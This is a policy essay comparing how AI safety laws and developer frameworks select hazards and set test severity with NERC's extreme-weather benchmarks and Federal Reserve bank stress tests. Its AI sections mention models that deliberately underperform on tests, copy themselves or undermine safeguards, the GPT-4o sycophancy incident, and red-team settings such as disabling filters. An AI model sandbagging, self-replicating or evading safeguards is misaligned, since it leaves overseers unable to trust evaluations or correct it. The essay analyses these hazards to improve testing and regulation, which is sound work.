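The American laws set a minimum severity as well as naming hazards. The California Legislature defines a risk as catastrophic only if it is foreseeable and material, and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 could fit the law's description of an unsupervised cyberattack, but developers would have to assess the risk of such an attack as catastrophic only if it could foreseeably cause harm on that scale.

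The American entry on cyberattack covers only attacks that a model carries out without human oversight. It would apply if a criminal gave a model a hospital network as a target and left it to work alone, but not if the criminal used the model to find weaknesses in the network and directed each step. The EU code covers such assistance if it enables large-scale attacks. A developer that tested only for independent attacks could therefore miss a danger that already exists at lower levels of autonomy.

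The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up gradually. A model could encourage self-harm in thousands of conversations without any one reaching the threshold. It could also help distort an election without injuring anyone or damaging property. Both harms are serious, but it is harder to show that a model caused them than that it helped someone make a weapon.

Lawmakers have a reason to keep such definitions narrow. A company that can be penalized for getting an assessment wrong needs to know what it must assess. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that fines in Illinois can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU code is voluntary, so it could include broader categories at less legal risk to developers, although the AI Act behind it is binding.

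A law can also narrow its list of hazards by requiring a closer link between the developer's activities and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* noted that New York's bill, as then written, covered harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. California's law covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to harm. A developer could foresee a model's role in a rare biological attack without thinking such an attack probable, so New York's wording might have excluded the most extreme hazards even though they were on the list.

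California's law contains no procedure like the EU's for finding other hazards. Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Those definitions determine which developers the law covers. The required review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so it could bring more companies under the law without adding any hazards. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage called for an annual official report with any recommended updates to the whole act. Such a report could propose new hazards, but officials would not have to search for them.

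These laws do phase in compliance. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but Latham & Watkins report that independent audits and certain other duties start a year later. It is the first state law to require such audits of frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier draft of California's law would have delayed audits until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The final California law requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require an annual audit. In Illinois, by contrast, developers know the hazards and the audit date from the start, and potential auditors have a reason to train staff.

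### OpenAI's two lists and other developers' choices

Developers also decide for themselves which hazards to test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has two lists. The "tracked" categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI sets capability thresholds for these and links them to safeguards. The "research" categories cover hazards that could become severe but don't yet meet its conditions for tracking. They include a model copying itself and surviving without human help, deliberately doing badly on tests, and undermining safeguards.

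OpenAI adds hazards to its tracked list in phases and publishes a second list of those still under research. One condition for tracking a hazard is that OpenAI can measure it. That is sensible for a threshold that may stop a release, but the hazards that are hardest to measure may stay on the weaker research list longest. For example, a model that deliberately fails tests could make the results for every other hazard unreliable, but this behavior is difficult to test for because the model hides what it can do. OpenAI committed to further work on the research categories but did not set a general deadline for moving them to the tracked list.

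OpenAI has also removed hazards. Its first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion and grouped nuclear and radiological threats with chemical and biological ones. The 2025 version moved nuclear and radiological threats to the research list and dropped persuasion, which OpenAI instead addresses through usage policies and rules for model behaviour. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025, two months after the EU included manipulation in its code.

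The companies therefore reached opposite decisions about a similar hazard in the same year. They disagree partly about what a framework is for. Persuasion often does harm gradually, and a company can respond by changing its rules or banning accounts, but it can't take back instructions for a biological weapon. That supports OpenAI's choice if the framework is only for sudden or irreversible harm, though the argument is weaker if a persuasive model could influence millions of people before the company noticed. A developer that has signed the EU code must assess manipulation anyway, so the mandatory list limits the effect of such removals.

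Anthropic also used a waiting list. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 set capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research, but listed cyber operations as an area needing more investigation. OpenAI had tracked cybersecurity since 2023. A regulator that adopted only the hazards on which all the main developers agreed would have left out a firm threshold for cyberattack at that time.

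### An illustration: two years without a test

A rough calculation with invented figures helps compare the cost of waiting with the cost of requiring a test before it is ready. Suppose a hazard has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $5 billion loss. The expected loss over two years is 2 × 0.02 × $5 billion, or $200 million. If a good test, together with the safeguards developers add in response, would prevent 30 percent of that loss, then waiting two years for the test costs $60 million in avoidable harm.

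An unready test could be available now. Running it for two years costs $15 million. It also has a 20 percent chance of wrongly delaying a safe model, at a cost of $100 million, which adds an expected $20 million and brings the total to $35 million. If the test achieves half the benefit of the good one, it prevents $30 million of harm and is not quite worth requiring. If it achieves three quarters, it prevents $45 million, for a net gain of $10 million. It breaks even at 35/60, or about 58 percent.

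A poor test may also make developers overconfident. In the more favourable case, the remaining expected loss is $155 million. If developers relax other precautions because their models have passed, and this raises that loss by 10 percent, the extra $15.5 million turns a $10 million gain into a $5.5 million loss. A rising-rate scenario might have given similar false comfort at Silicon Valley Bank.

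The answer also depends heavily on the probability of the event. A test that achieves half the benefit breaks even at an annual probability of about 2.3 percent. Well-informed people might disagree by a factor of ten about the probability of a new AI hazard, so a regulator can't decide from this calculation alone. The calculation does show that a high expected loss justifies an unready test only if the test would prevent a reasonable share of that loss.

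A third option is to name the hazard now and set a date for the test. In the meantime, developers would have to write scenarios, run trial tests and share the results with the regulator, but a poor trial result would not automatically block a release. Suppose this costs $5 million over the two years and prevents $15 million of harm, a quarter of the good test's benefit, because some developers act on what they find. The net gain is $10 million, which equals the favourable result for the unready test, with no expected cost from wrongly delayed models.

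It may be too generous to assume that developers would act voluntarily. When Silicon Valley Bank failed its own liquidity tests, its managers softened the tests' assumptions. A firm date for the binding test is therefore important. On these figures, if the date slips by another two years, the trial arrangement still prevents only $15 million of the $60 million in harm that a good test could prevent.

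## Choosing events from past records

Once a regulator names a hazard, someone has to choose an event to test. For heat and cold, NERC could search 43 years of temperature data for the worst days. Anyone with the data can repeat most of its procedure, but the results depend on what NERC chose to measure and on the weather that happened to occur in those years.

### From hourly temperatures to a shortlist

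For the United States, NERC used hourly temperatures from 1980 to 2022 from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). PNNL reconstructed them with a computer model in cells 12 km across, which avoids gaps between weather stations but can introduce errors. Telos Energy, the consultancy that searched the data for extreme events, made only limited checks on it, according to Mallory (2024), in *NERC Project 2023-07 Project Update*. PNNL's data did not cover Canada, so Telos used readings from 13 weather stations there.

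NERC describes the following steps:

1. Average the temperatures over each zone, an area with similar weather and a shared power system. Places with more people or higher electricity demand count for more.
2. Find each day's highest and lowest temperature in the zone.
3. Average the daily highs over three days centred on each date, and do the same for the daily lows.
4. Rank these averages and keep the 40 hottest and 40 coldest for each zone.
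5. Where two entries in a zone fall within a week of each other, keep only the more extreme one.
6. Put a one-week window around each remaining date, and treat dates in different zones as one event if their windows share at least one day.
7. Shortlist an event if it is among the two most extreme in any zone, or among the five most extreme in at least three zones.

Suppose there are three zones, West, Middle and East. In West, the lowest temperatures on 7, 8, 9 and 10 February are 4, −2, 1 and 7°F. The three-day average centred on 8 February is 1°F, and the one centred on 9 February is 2°F. Both days may be among West's 40 coldest, but NERC would keep only 8 February.

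The cold is worst in Middle on 10 February and in East on 13 February. The window around West's date runs from 5 to 11 February, and East's runs from 10 to 16 February. These windows overlap, so the three dates become one event from 5 to 16 February. The table compares this event with two other cold spells, using invented ranks.

| Cold spell | West | Middle | East | Shortlisted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
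| February, year 6 | 4th | 3rd | 5th | Yes, top five in three zones |
| January, year 15 | 1st | 18th | Outside top 40 | Yes, top two in West |
| December, year 22 | 3rd | 4th | 6th | No |

The shortlist excludes the December spell, although it was colder than the February one in West and ranked only one place below it in the other two zones. The shortlist includes the January spell even though it barely affected Middle and did not affect East.

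In the version Mallory presented, the rule produced 17 cold events and 27 heat events from the real data. There were more heatwaves because they tend to be more local than cold spells.

Removing near-duplicates is also important because a few events can account for all of the most extreme averages. Mallory lists the 20 hottest three-day averages for the Southeast before this step, and they come from only five heatwaves, with 11 from August 2007. The 20 coldest come from nine cold spells.

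### The recommended events

NERC recommended one cold event and one heat event from the shortlist for each of three large regions, but gave no formula for this last step. The table also includes the ranks from Mallory's shortlist, which divided the continent into 16 zones.

| Region | Hazard | Recommended event | Zones that rank it | Zones that rank it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | Cold | 17 December 1990 to 2 January 1991 | 7 | 5 |
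| Centre and Southeast | Cold | 19 to 27 December 1989 | 7 | 2 |
| Northeast | Cold | 13 to 29 January 1994 | 6 | 2 |
| West | Heat | 13 to 26 July 2006 | 6 | 0 |
| Centre and Southeast | Heat | 21 June to 9 July 2012 | 6 | 2 |
| Northeast | Heat | 16 to 25 July 2011 (printed as 2021) | 6 | 0 |

NERC's process document dates the Northeast's heatwave to July 2021. This is probably a misprint, because the shortlist has an event on the same days in 2011 and none in 2021. NERC's recommended cold date for the Southeast, 25 December 1989, also needs checking. In Mallory's figures, the coldest averages of that spell fell on 22, 23 and 24 December, and 25 December is not among the zone's 20 coldest days. A planner who copied NERC's date could be using one that fails NERC's own criterion.

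NERC's recommendations omit the most extreme cold event it found, a freeze across the contiguous United States from 20 to 29 December 1983. The freeze produced one of the ten coldest three-day averages in each of ten zones. NERC does not explain the omission. The library it published in April 2025 recommends no events.

The ranks may explain why the 1983 freeze was not recommended. It was the second coldest on record in two zones but the coldest in none, while each of the three recommended freezes was the coldest in at least two. Someone choosing region by region would therefore tend to prefer those three, even though none of them ranked as high across as much of the continent.

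If planners follow the recommendations, neighbouring regions will study freezes from different years, which is the problem that FERC wanted consistent events to prevent. A study of the December 1983 freeze could have tested power transfers across most of the country. It would also have avoided Entergy's objection to artificially large events, because that freeze really happened.

For western heat, NERC favoured the July 2006 heatwave, which was more widespread than the one in late June 2021. The 2006 event ranks between second and ninth in six zones. The 2021 event ranks first in two zones, evidently the Pacific Northwest and western Canada, but only 16th and 21st in two others. July 2006 is therefore a reasonable common event for the West as a whole but a poor one for the Pacific Northwest, where planners would be preparing for less heat than the region has already had.

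Planners don't have to accept either choice. Under NERC's top-20 rule, those in the Pacific Northwest could use the June 2021 event without California having to do the same. NERC proposed a more flexible version of the standard after the first two drafts each won less than 19 percent support in industry ballots. Mallory lists the benchmark events as a main concern both times.

The same freedom allows planners to choose a milder event. In the Southeast, the coldest three-day average is 0.6°F and the 20th coldest is 13.8°F. One commenter wanted planners to choose from a smaller number, such as the three most severe. The team drafting the standard replied in NERC's *Summary Response to TPL-008-1 Draft 3 Comments Received* (2024) that even ten events might not give planners the full picture. That reply supports having planners look at 20 events, but it doesn't justify letting them test against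 the mildest.

### Temperature and harm to the grid

Winter Storm Elliott led to rolling blackouts in December 2022, but its coldest three-day average temperature ranks only 12th in the Southeast, and the storm did not make the shortlist. NERC's *Extreme Heat and Cold Weather Benchmark Events Example* (2024) nevertheless uses Elliott to show planners how to find the hours when their zone was most vulnerable. The February 2021 freeze, which cut power to more than 4.5 million homes in Texas, made the shortlist, but NERC recommended December 1989 for Texas instead.

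The commenter who wanted a shorter list also proposed ranking events by how much generation fell short of demand. Temperature alone does not determine that shortfall, because wind can make buildings lose heat faster and equipment freeze sooner at the same temperature. The drafting team defended the number of events but did not respond to the ranking proposal.

There is still a good case for choosing events by temperature. Planners can compare temperatures across decades, whereas a shortage in 1983 depended on the power stations and heating systems of the time, many of which are gone. After choosing the events, planners can apply the old weather to a model of the future grid. It would be better, but more laborious, to run every year's weather through that model first and choose the events that cause the largest shortfalls.

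According to NERC, the hourly data files include humidity, sunlight and wind speed, but only for days on each zone's lists of the 40 hottest and coldest, so a planner cannot use them to find a still, overcast week with ordinary winter temperatures. The hottest days are also not necessarily the hardest for a grid with many solar farms, because solar output tends to be higher during widespread heat. The original PNNL data covers the other days, so a planner with enough staff could search it.

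EPRI warns in *Extreme Temperatures and the Grid* that planning for more intense events can create a false sense of security if planners don't also fix gaps in their data. For instance, making a modelled heatwave five degrees hotter would be of little use if nobody knew the temperature at which a given type of power station starts to fail.

### What a 43-year record can miss

If an event has a 1-in-50 chance of happening each year, and the years are independent and the odds stay the same, the chance that it never appears in a 43-year record is 0.98⁴³, or about 42 percent. For a 1-in-100 event, the chance is about 65 percent. Among 20 zones with 43-year records, an average of about eight would have no 1-in-50 event on record. Neighbouring zones share much of their weather, but this doesn't change the average. A zone would need almost 150 years of data to have a 95 percent chance of recording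 at least one 1-in-50 event.

Portland, Oregon, reached 116°F in June 2021. Its previous record was 107°F. If NERC had built its library in 2020, nothing in the Pacific Northwest's record would have prepared planners for that heat.

Some utilities nevertheless wanted a shorter record. One commenter suggested about 20 years, arguing that older temperatures might not reflect present conditions, and another suggested 50. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for TPL-008-1* (2024) defends the 40-year minimum because many of the worst events happened in the 1980s and 1990s. In PJM's area, the five worst cold events in the 43-year record were all between 1983 and 1994.

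NERC was right to reject the shorter period. A 25-year record ending in 2022 would have excluded all three recommended cold events, and a record of that length has about a 60 percent chance of missing a 1-in-50 event. The argument about changing conditions is stronger for heat. As the climate warms, past heat extremes become a weaker guide to future ones, and a longer record does not correct this. NERC gave recent events no extra weight and did not use climate projections, although the PNNL dataset includes projections up to 2099. When FERC approved the standard, it said it expected NERC to keep working to expand the library to include such projections.

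Planners can also use records from other places. Van Loon (2023), in *Comparing Local Versus Hemispheric Perspectives of Extreme Heat Events*, distinguishes the likelihood of an extreme at one location from how often such extremes occur over a large area. An event expected once in 50 years in a single zone will hit at least one of 20 zones much more often. Planners in a zone with few extremes on record could therefore study how far its neighbours' worst events departed from their normal weather. The climate scientist McKinnon mentions sharing information across time and space in this way, as well as large ensembles, in which researchers run a climate model many times to see how much more extreme an event could be than anything observed.

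### Whether another definition would select other events

NERC could have defined a heatwave differently, for example as a run of days above a fixed temperature. *What technical choices matter to characterize heat wave and cold snap events* (Wan, Burleyson and Voisin, 2025) compared 12 definitions and several ways of averaging temperatures over an area, using data from 1980 to 2024. Some definitions produced similar lists of events, with similar events at the top. Definitions that used moving averages, as NERC's does, identified events with markedly different characteristics.

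The method of averaging over an area had little effect on the intensity, frequency or duration of events, but it strongly affected how much of a region they appeared to cover. The top events stayed largely the same, with small changes in rank. The accompanying *Heat wave and cold snap event library under various technical choices* (2025) measures coverage by the share of counties affected and offers averages that weight counties equally, by area or by population.

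So the choice of formula matters fairly little for the worst events, including December 1983. It probably matters more for the shortlist, because NERC applies strict cut-offs to the ranks. In the three-zone example above, the December spell would make the list if it ranked one place higher in East. Planners can check for such cases with PNNL's *Extreme Events Reliability EXplorer (REX)*, an online tool for exploring libraries of events and documenting why planners in different regions selected a particular event.

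### What AI incident records can supply

AI's closest equivalent to a weather record is a handful of public incident databases. The non-profit AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and its editors group news reports about the same event into one entry. It has well over a thousand entries, including a fatal crash involving a self-driving test car, chatbots that gave dangerous advice, and many recent cases of deepfake fraud. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, uses software to find and classify incidents in news articles. MITRE, an American research organisation, collects case studies of attacks on AI systems, including some that researchers carried out as demonstrations.

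PNNL's data has a temperature for every hour, mild or extreme, but an AI incident usually enters a database only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to AI and makes it public. Suppose AI contributes to 200 frauds and 1,000 cases of workplace discrimination, and the press reports half of the frauds but only 2 percent of the discrimination cases. The database would then contain 100 frauds and 20 cases of discrimination, although discrimination was five times as common. The databases also rarely show how often people used a system without harm, so a rise in entries may mean that the system became more dangerous, more popular or more newsworthy.

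For these reasons, evaluators can't rank AI hazards by counting entries, as NERC ranks cold days. Individual entries are more useful, because each describes how harm came about. Evaluators can treat an entry much as grid planners treat an old freeze, keeping the cause and updating everything else. For example, after OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a test that repeated the conversations users had posted online might show only that OpenAI had fixed the model's replies in those conversations. A better scenario would keep the pattern of an upset user seeking approval for a rash plan, but vary the plan, the wording and the length of the conversation.

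Evaluators also need to remove duplicates by cause rather than by date. A hundred entries about cloned voices in phone scams may contain only one or two distinct scenarios, just as 11 of the Southeast's 20 hottest averages came from August 2007. Evaluators might also adapt NERC's shortlist rule by including the worst incidents in each area of use and adding less severe ones that have appeared in several unrelated products.

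A list drawn only from these databases would have serious gaps. There is no publicly known case of AI helping someone carry out a mass-casualty biological attack, so the list would omit a hazard that both the EU code and the American state laws name. It would also miss most attempts that safeguards stopped, failures inside a developer's offices, and harms that build up too gradually for anyone to report as an event. If a model deliberately hides its abilities during tests, there may be no incident to record until it uses them.

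Official reporting may fill some of the gaps by informing officials of events that never reach the press. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and developers that sign the EU code must report serious incidents to the AI Office. But developers can report only the incidents they notice, and outside evaluators may see only summaries of California's reports because the state exempts them from its public records law.

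Laboratory experiments can reveal a hazard before it appears in an incident database. For example, Anthropic's research on sycophancy appeared well over a year before sycophancy in the GPT-4o update became a widely reported incident. An evaluator who waited for a database entry would probably have added a test for sycophancy only after the update was released to the public.

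## Setting severity when the record is thin

After choosing an event, a regulator must decide how extreme to make it. NERC's method mostly settles this because it uses the temperatures from a real freeze. The Federal Reserve invents its recession, so it has to choose the numbers, and it has few examples to work from. It counts five severe recessions in the United States in the past half-century, including one during the COVID-19 pandemic.

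### The guides for unemployment and house prices

The Federal Reserve limits its own discretion with written guides that set how far and how fast a variable should move. Its November 2025 notice of proposed rules, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*, keeps the existing guides for unemployment and house prices and explains the reasoning behind them.

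Under the Federal Reserve's unemployment guide, the rate rises by 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters. If that leaves it below 10 percent, the Federal Reserve normally raises the peak to at least that level. Unemployment rose by 3 to 5 points in every severe recession of the past half-century except the pandemic, and its peak in severe recessions has averaged 10 percent. The rise is typically meant to be about 4 points, but larger after a long expansion, when risks have built up, and smaller early in a recovery.

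The starting rate determines how much of this choice remains:

| Unemployment at the start | Peak after a rise of 3 to 5 points | Peak with the 10 percent minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 7.5% to 9.5% | 10% |
| 6% | 9% to 11% | 10% to 11% |
| 8% | 11% to 13% | 11% to 13% |

Unemployment in the 2026 scenario started at 4.5 percent, so a 5-point rise would have taken it only to 9.5 percent. The 10 percent minimum therefore set the peak and increased the rise to 5.5 points. Officials' view of the risks could not affect the peak unless they were willing to go beyond the guide. The same will happen whenever unemployment starts at 5 percent or less.

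The guide also sets the path of unemployment, which rises fastest at the beginning so that banks have little time to adjust. If unemployment starts at u₀ and peaks at u₁ after T quarters, the rate after t quarters is u₀ + (u₁ − u₀)(2t/T − t²/T²). In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaks in the seventh quarter. The formula gives a rate of about 6.0 percent after one quarter and 7.2 percent after two, by which time almost half the total increase has happened.

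Severity is harder to set for house prices because the national index that the Federal Reserve uses had hardly ever declined before the crash that began in 2006. A guide based on past falls in that index would have been much too mild. The Federal Reserve instead uses the ratio of house prices to disposable income per person, which doesn't drift upwards over time. Under the guide, this ratio falls by 25 percent or to its low point of early 2012, whichever is the larger fall.

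The 25 percent figure is the ratio's average fall in three national housing slumps since 1980. In the slump that began in 2006 the ratio fell by more than 40 percent, so the other two falls must have averaged less than 18 percent. A single episode therefore accounts for much of the guide's severity. The Federal Reserve also cites regional slumps to support the figure, in Texas in the 1980s and in New England and California in the early 1990s. In all three places the ratio fell steeply and a regional banking crisis followed.

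House prices in the 2026 scenario fall by 30 percent. The Federal Reserve calculates them by multiplying the price-to-income ratio by income per person, which also changes during the scenario. For example, if the ratio fell by 25 percent and income by 4 percent, prices would fall by 28 percent, because 0.75 × 0.96 = 0.72.

In the three national slumps, the ratio took 19 to 30 quarters to reach its lowest point, but the whole scenario lasts only 13. The Federal Reserve therefore looked for the steepest stretches within each slump, and normally puts the low point between the eighth and tenth quarters. From 2023 to 2025 it put the low point in the seventh quarter, because it thought houses were very overvalued and wanted to test a sudden correction.

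Commercial property prices fall by 39 percent in the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario. The Federal Reserve had no published guide for these prices until its 2025 notice, which proposed guides for commercial property, share prices, bond yields and several other variables. It kept the 2026 scenario consistent with these proposals, although it had not yet adopted them.

An economic model generates the paths of national output, income, inflation and the three-month Treasury rate. It includes a Phillips curve, which links high unemployment to low inflation, and a Taylor rule, under which the central bank cuts interest rates when inflation falls and the economy weakens. Short-term rates therefore fall as unemployment rises, as in most earlier scenarios.

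### Too mild or too harsh

A scenario can be more severe than nearly everything in the historical record and still be too mild. In early 2009 the Federal Reserve tested banks against unemployment of 8.9 percent by the end of that year, well above the level in most post-war recessions. But the actual rate was already 8.5 percent in March and reached 10 percent in October. The Federal Reserve now cites this as a reason to let some variables exceed their historical range. It also cites a 2015 study by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, who found that the official stress test for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had contributed to their failure.

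A more severe test can also raise the capital banks need, which may lead them to lend less, especially to riskier customers. The Federal Reserve cites some evidence that small and young businesses received less credit in counties where the tested banks had a large share of the market, although other researchers found that businesses largely replaced those loans by borrowing elsewhere. A test that became harsher in every downturn could also lead banks to cut lending when the economy was already weak. The unemployment guide therefore allows a smaller rise when the rate is already high.

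The draft 2026 scenario drew only five comments. According to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026), one commenter called it overly severe and implausible given current market conditions, but nobody proposed a fundamentally different type of scenario. The Federal Reserve reduced a few of the shocks to trading portfolios and otherwise kept the severity much the same. Calm markets are weak evidence against a severe scenario because banks often take on more risk when recent losses have been low.

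The ECB, the euro area's central bank, judges severity more systematically, by comparing each EU-wide scenario with past extremes and with the range of outcomes that economic models project from current conditions. By these measures, the scenarios became more severe until 2023 and levelled off in 2025. The comparison with models accounts for present risks, which a historical record can't do, but the result depends on the models.

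That dependence is one reason the Federal Reserve decided not to choose its scenario by probability, for example by using an outcome with a 1 percent chance of occurring. It also noted that such an outcome might not be a recession of a given severity, whereas its own approach guarantees one.

### The room left for newly noticed risks

Officials can respond to a new risk by choosing a harsher value within a guide's range. They can also go outside the range to reflect what the Federal Reserve calls a "salient risk", one that appears much higher than normal. In 2024, for instance, the Federal Reserve singled out types of commercial property that were vulnerable because more people worked from home. It expects to make such adjustments rarely, and to explain them when it publishes the draft scenario for comment.

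This works for a risk that supervisors can already see in the data, but is less useful for one they only suspect. The 2025 notice proposed deleting a paragraph of the scenario policy to limit how far officials would consider "risks of uncertain significance". The Federal Reserve acknowledged that the deletion would reduce its ability to test for "emerging and untested risks", but expected the remaining test to be credible. The deletion would make the test more predictable, but the significance of a new hazard is nearly always uncertain at first, so it would also remove flexibility where a list based on past recessions is weakest.

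The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised its changes to the stress test on 30 September by a vote of six to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules are largely similar to the proposals, according to the Brazilian news report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* (TNOnline). Barr, who opposed them, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and leave it unable to show whether the largest banks had enough capital.

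From 2028, one of the Federal Reserve's changes will also slow the response to a new risk by basing a bank's capital requirement on the average of its two most recent annual tests. If a newly added risk increased the projected fall in a bank's capital ratio from 3 to 4 percentage points, the bank's requirement would rise by only half a percentage point in the first year. But the Federal Reserve expects the changes as a whole to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half, TNOnline reports.

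### Searching for the worst plausible scenario

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, asks for stress scenarios that are plausible and severe and that suggest ways to reduce risk. In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) turned these requirements into a procedure. The tester defines a set of plausible scenarios, then searches it for the one that causes the largest loss.

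A common way to define such a region is with the Mahalanobis distance. This measures how far a scenario lies from expected conditions, allowing for how much each factor usually varies and how the factors usually move together. For two factors, x and y, each measured in standard deviations from its expected value, the distance d is given by:

d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the factors. It runs from −1, when they always move in opposite directions, to 1, when they always move together. An unusual combination has a larger distance than a familiar one, even if each factor moves by the same amount in both.

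Let x be unemployment and y be interest rates, with a correlation of −0.6, so rates tend to fall when unemployment rises. The regulator allows any scenario with a distance of up to 2. A credit card lender loses one unit of capital for each standard deviation that unemployment rises, and a bank that holds mostly long-term bonds loses one unit for each standard deviation that interest rates rise.

The worst scenario for the card lender has unemployment 2 standard deviations above its expected value. The most plausible level of interest rates is then −0.6 × 2 = −1.2, in the same units. With these values, the formula gives (4 − 2.88 + 1.44) / 0.64 = 4, so the distance is 2. For the bond-heavy bank, the two values are swapped. The table also includes a scenario in which both factors rise equally.

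| Scenario | Unemployment | Interest rates | Card lender | Bond-heavy bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst for the card lender | 2 | −1.2 | Loses 2 | Gains 1.2 |
| Worst for the bond-heavy bank | −1.2 | 2 | Gains 1.2 | Loses 2 |
| Both factors rise equally | 0.89 | 0.89 | Loses 0.89 | Loses 0.89 |

All three scenarios are equally plausible by this measure. A regulator who used only the card lender's scenario would see the bond-heavy bank gain, as a bank like Silicon Valley Bank would have on its bonds in the 2022 test.

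Making the scenario harsher would not help. At a distance of 4, the card lender's worst scenario has unemployment at 4 and interest rates at −2.4, so the bond-heavy bank's gain doubles. The Federal Reserve argues that no single scenario can cover everything, so its scenario must be severe enough for banks to survive other events that cause similar losses. This argument works for banks that lose money in a recession with falling rates, but not for a bank whose main exposure is to rising rates.

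The 2026 rules partly address this problem for banks with large trading portfolios. The Federal Reserve will test these banks against two market shocks each year and count whichever causes the larger loss at each bank, according to TNOnline.

Breuer and colleagues also considered how to set the factors that the tester doesn't want to stress. They showed that, among the approaches then in use, setting these factors to their expected values given the stressed ones makes the scenario most plausible. In the example, raising unemployment by 2 while leaving interest rates at their usual level would give a distance of 2.5, beyond the permitted limit. The Federal Reserve does something similar when it uses its economic model to derive short-term rates from unemployment. But the most plausible path for interest rates may also hide a bank's exposure to them.

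The permitted distance is still a matter of judgement. If the two factors follow a normal distribution, about 13.5 percent of outcomes lie beyond a distance of 2. A regulator could fix that percentage instead of the distance, but the worst loss would then depend on how many factors were in the calculation. With ten factors, the distance would have to be about 3.9 to exclude the same share of outcomes. The card lender's worst loss would nearly double, even though the lender was still exposed only to unemployment. Breuer and colleagues proposed a measure of plausibility that avoids this problem. *Extremely (un)likely*, by Archer and Selmi, presents a framework that is also unaffected by adding unrelated factors and that generates several equally likely and equally harmful scenarios.

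Someone also has to define what counts as severe. In *A Severity Function Approach to Scenario Selection*, Mokinski (2017) uses a forecasting model to judge plausibility and a separate formula that the user chooses to judge severity. This makes the definition of severity explicit and so easier to challenge. But a regulator who based the formula only on losses from unemployment would still arrive at the card lender's scenario.

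A thin record weakens all of these calculations, because the correlation is estimated from past data. If the estimate were −0.6 from 12 independent observations, such as one per recession, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.87 to −0.04. At −0.04, interest rates would hardly fall in the card lender's worst scenario, and the bond-heavy bank would roughly break even. Quarterly data would give many more observations, but most would come from ordinary times, and factors may move together differently in a crisis. It is therefore sensible to repeat the search with several correlations, including a positive one to represent a recession with rising rates.

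### When the regulator does not know the exposures

The search also assumes that the regulator knows how each bank would lose money. The economists Parlatore and Philippon dropped this assumption in *Designing Stress Scenarios* (2022). In their model, a regulator asks banks to report their losses under hypothetical scenarios, learns about their exposures from the answers, and then decides what to do. The regulator therefore chooses scenarios partly for the information they will produce.

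In the previous example, suppose a bank reports a loss of 0.8 in the scenario with unemployment at 2 standard deviations and interest rates at −1.2. It might lose 0.4 for each standard deviation of unemployment and nothing from interest rates, since 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Or it might lose 1 for each standard deviation of either factor, since 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. Doubling both shocks would double the loss in either case, so the regulator still could not tell which was true.

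The scenario with unemployment at −1.2 and interest rates at 2 would distinguish a bank exposed only to unemployment, which would report a gain of 0.48, from one exposed to both factors, which would report a loss of 0.8. Real banks' reports contain errors, and their losses may accelerate as a shock grows. For these reasons, a harsher scenario can provide new information, but a scenario that moves the factors in a different direction will often provide more.

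How much detail the regulator needs depends on what it can do with the results. A rough estimate of a bank's losses may be enough to set an overall capital requirement. But to order a bank to reduce a particular risk, the regulator has to know where the losses would come from.

None of these methods can add a factor that the model leaves out. A search over unemployment and interest rates will never produce a rapid run on deposits, however large the permitted distance, because the calculation does not include the speed of withdrawals. Someone has to think of adding it, and the regulator would then need to estimate how withdrawals move with unemployment and interest rates. With only a few bank runs on record, that estimate would be largely guesswork.

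### Severity settings in AI tests

People who evaluate AI models have no reliable distribution for calculating how plausible a scenario is. For misuse, they can instead define severity by how much effort and help go into getting the model to cause harm.

| Setting | Milder test | More severe test |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The model gets one try | The model gets hundreds of tries, and one success is enough |
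| Compute | The model must stop after a short run | The model can work for days |
| Expert help | The model or a novice user works alone | A specialist corrects mistakes and suggests next steps |
| Tools | The model can only write text | The model can run code, search the internet and use hacking software |
| Safeguards | Refusals and filters are active | The evaluator switches off filters and uses a version trained not to refuse |

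The number of attempts alone can reverse a result. If a model breaks into a simulated company network in 2 percent of independent attempts, an evaluator who runs 10 attempts has about an 82 percent chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Even a model with a true success rate of 25 percent would fail all 10 attempts more than 5 percent of the time, so seeing no successes in 10 attempts is weak evidence of safety.

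Allowing more attempts does not always make a test more realistic. An attacker looking for flaws in downloaded software can keep trying until the money runs out, but someone breaking into a live network may alert its defenders with the first failure. A test of a network attack should therefore simulate the defenders and stop the attempt when they detect it.

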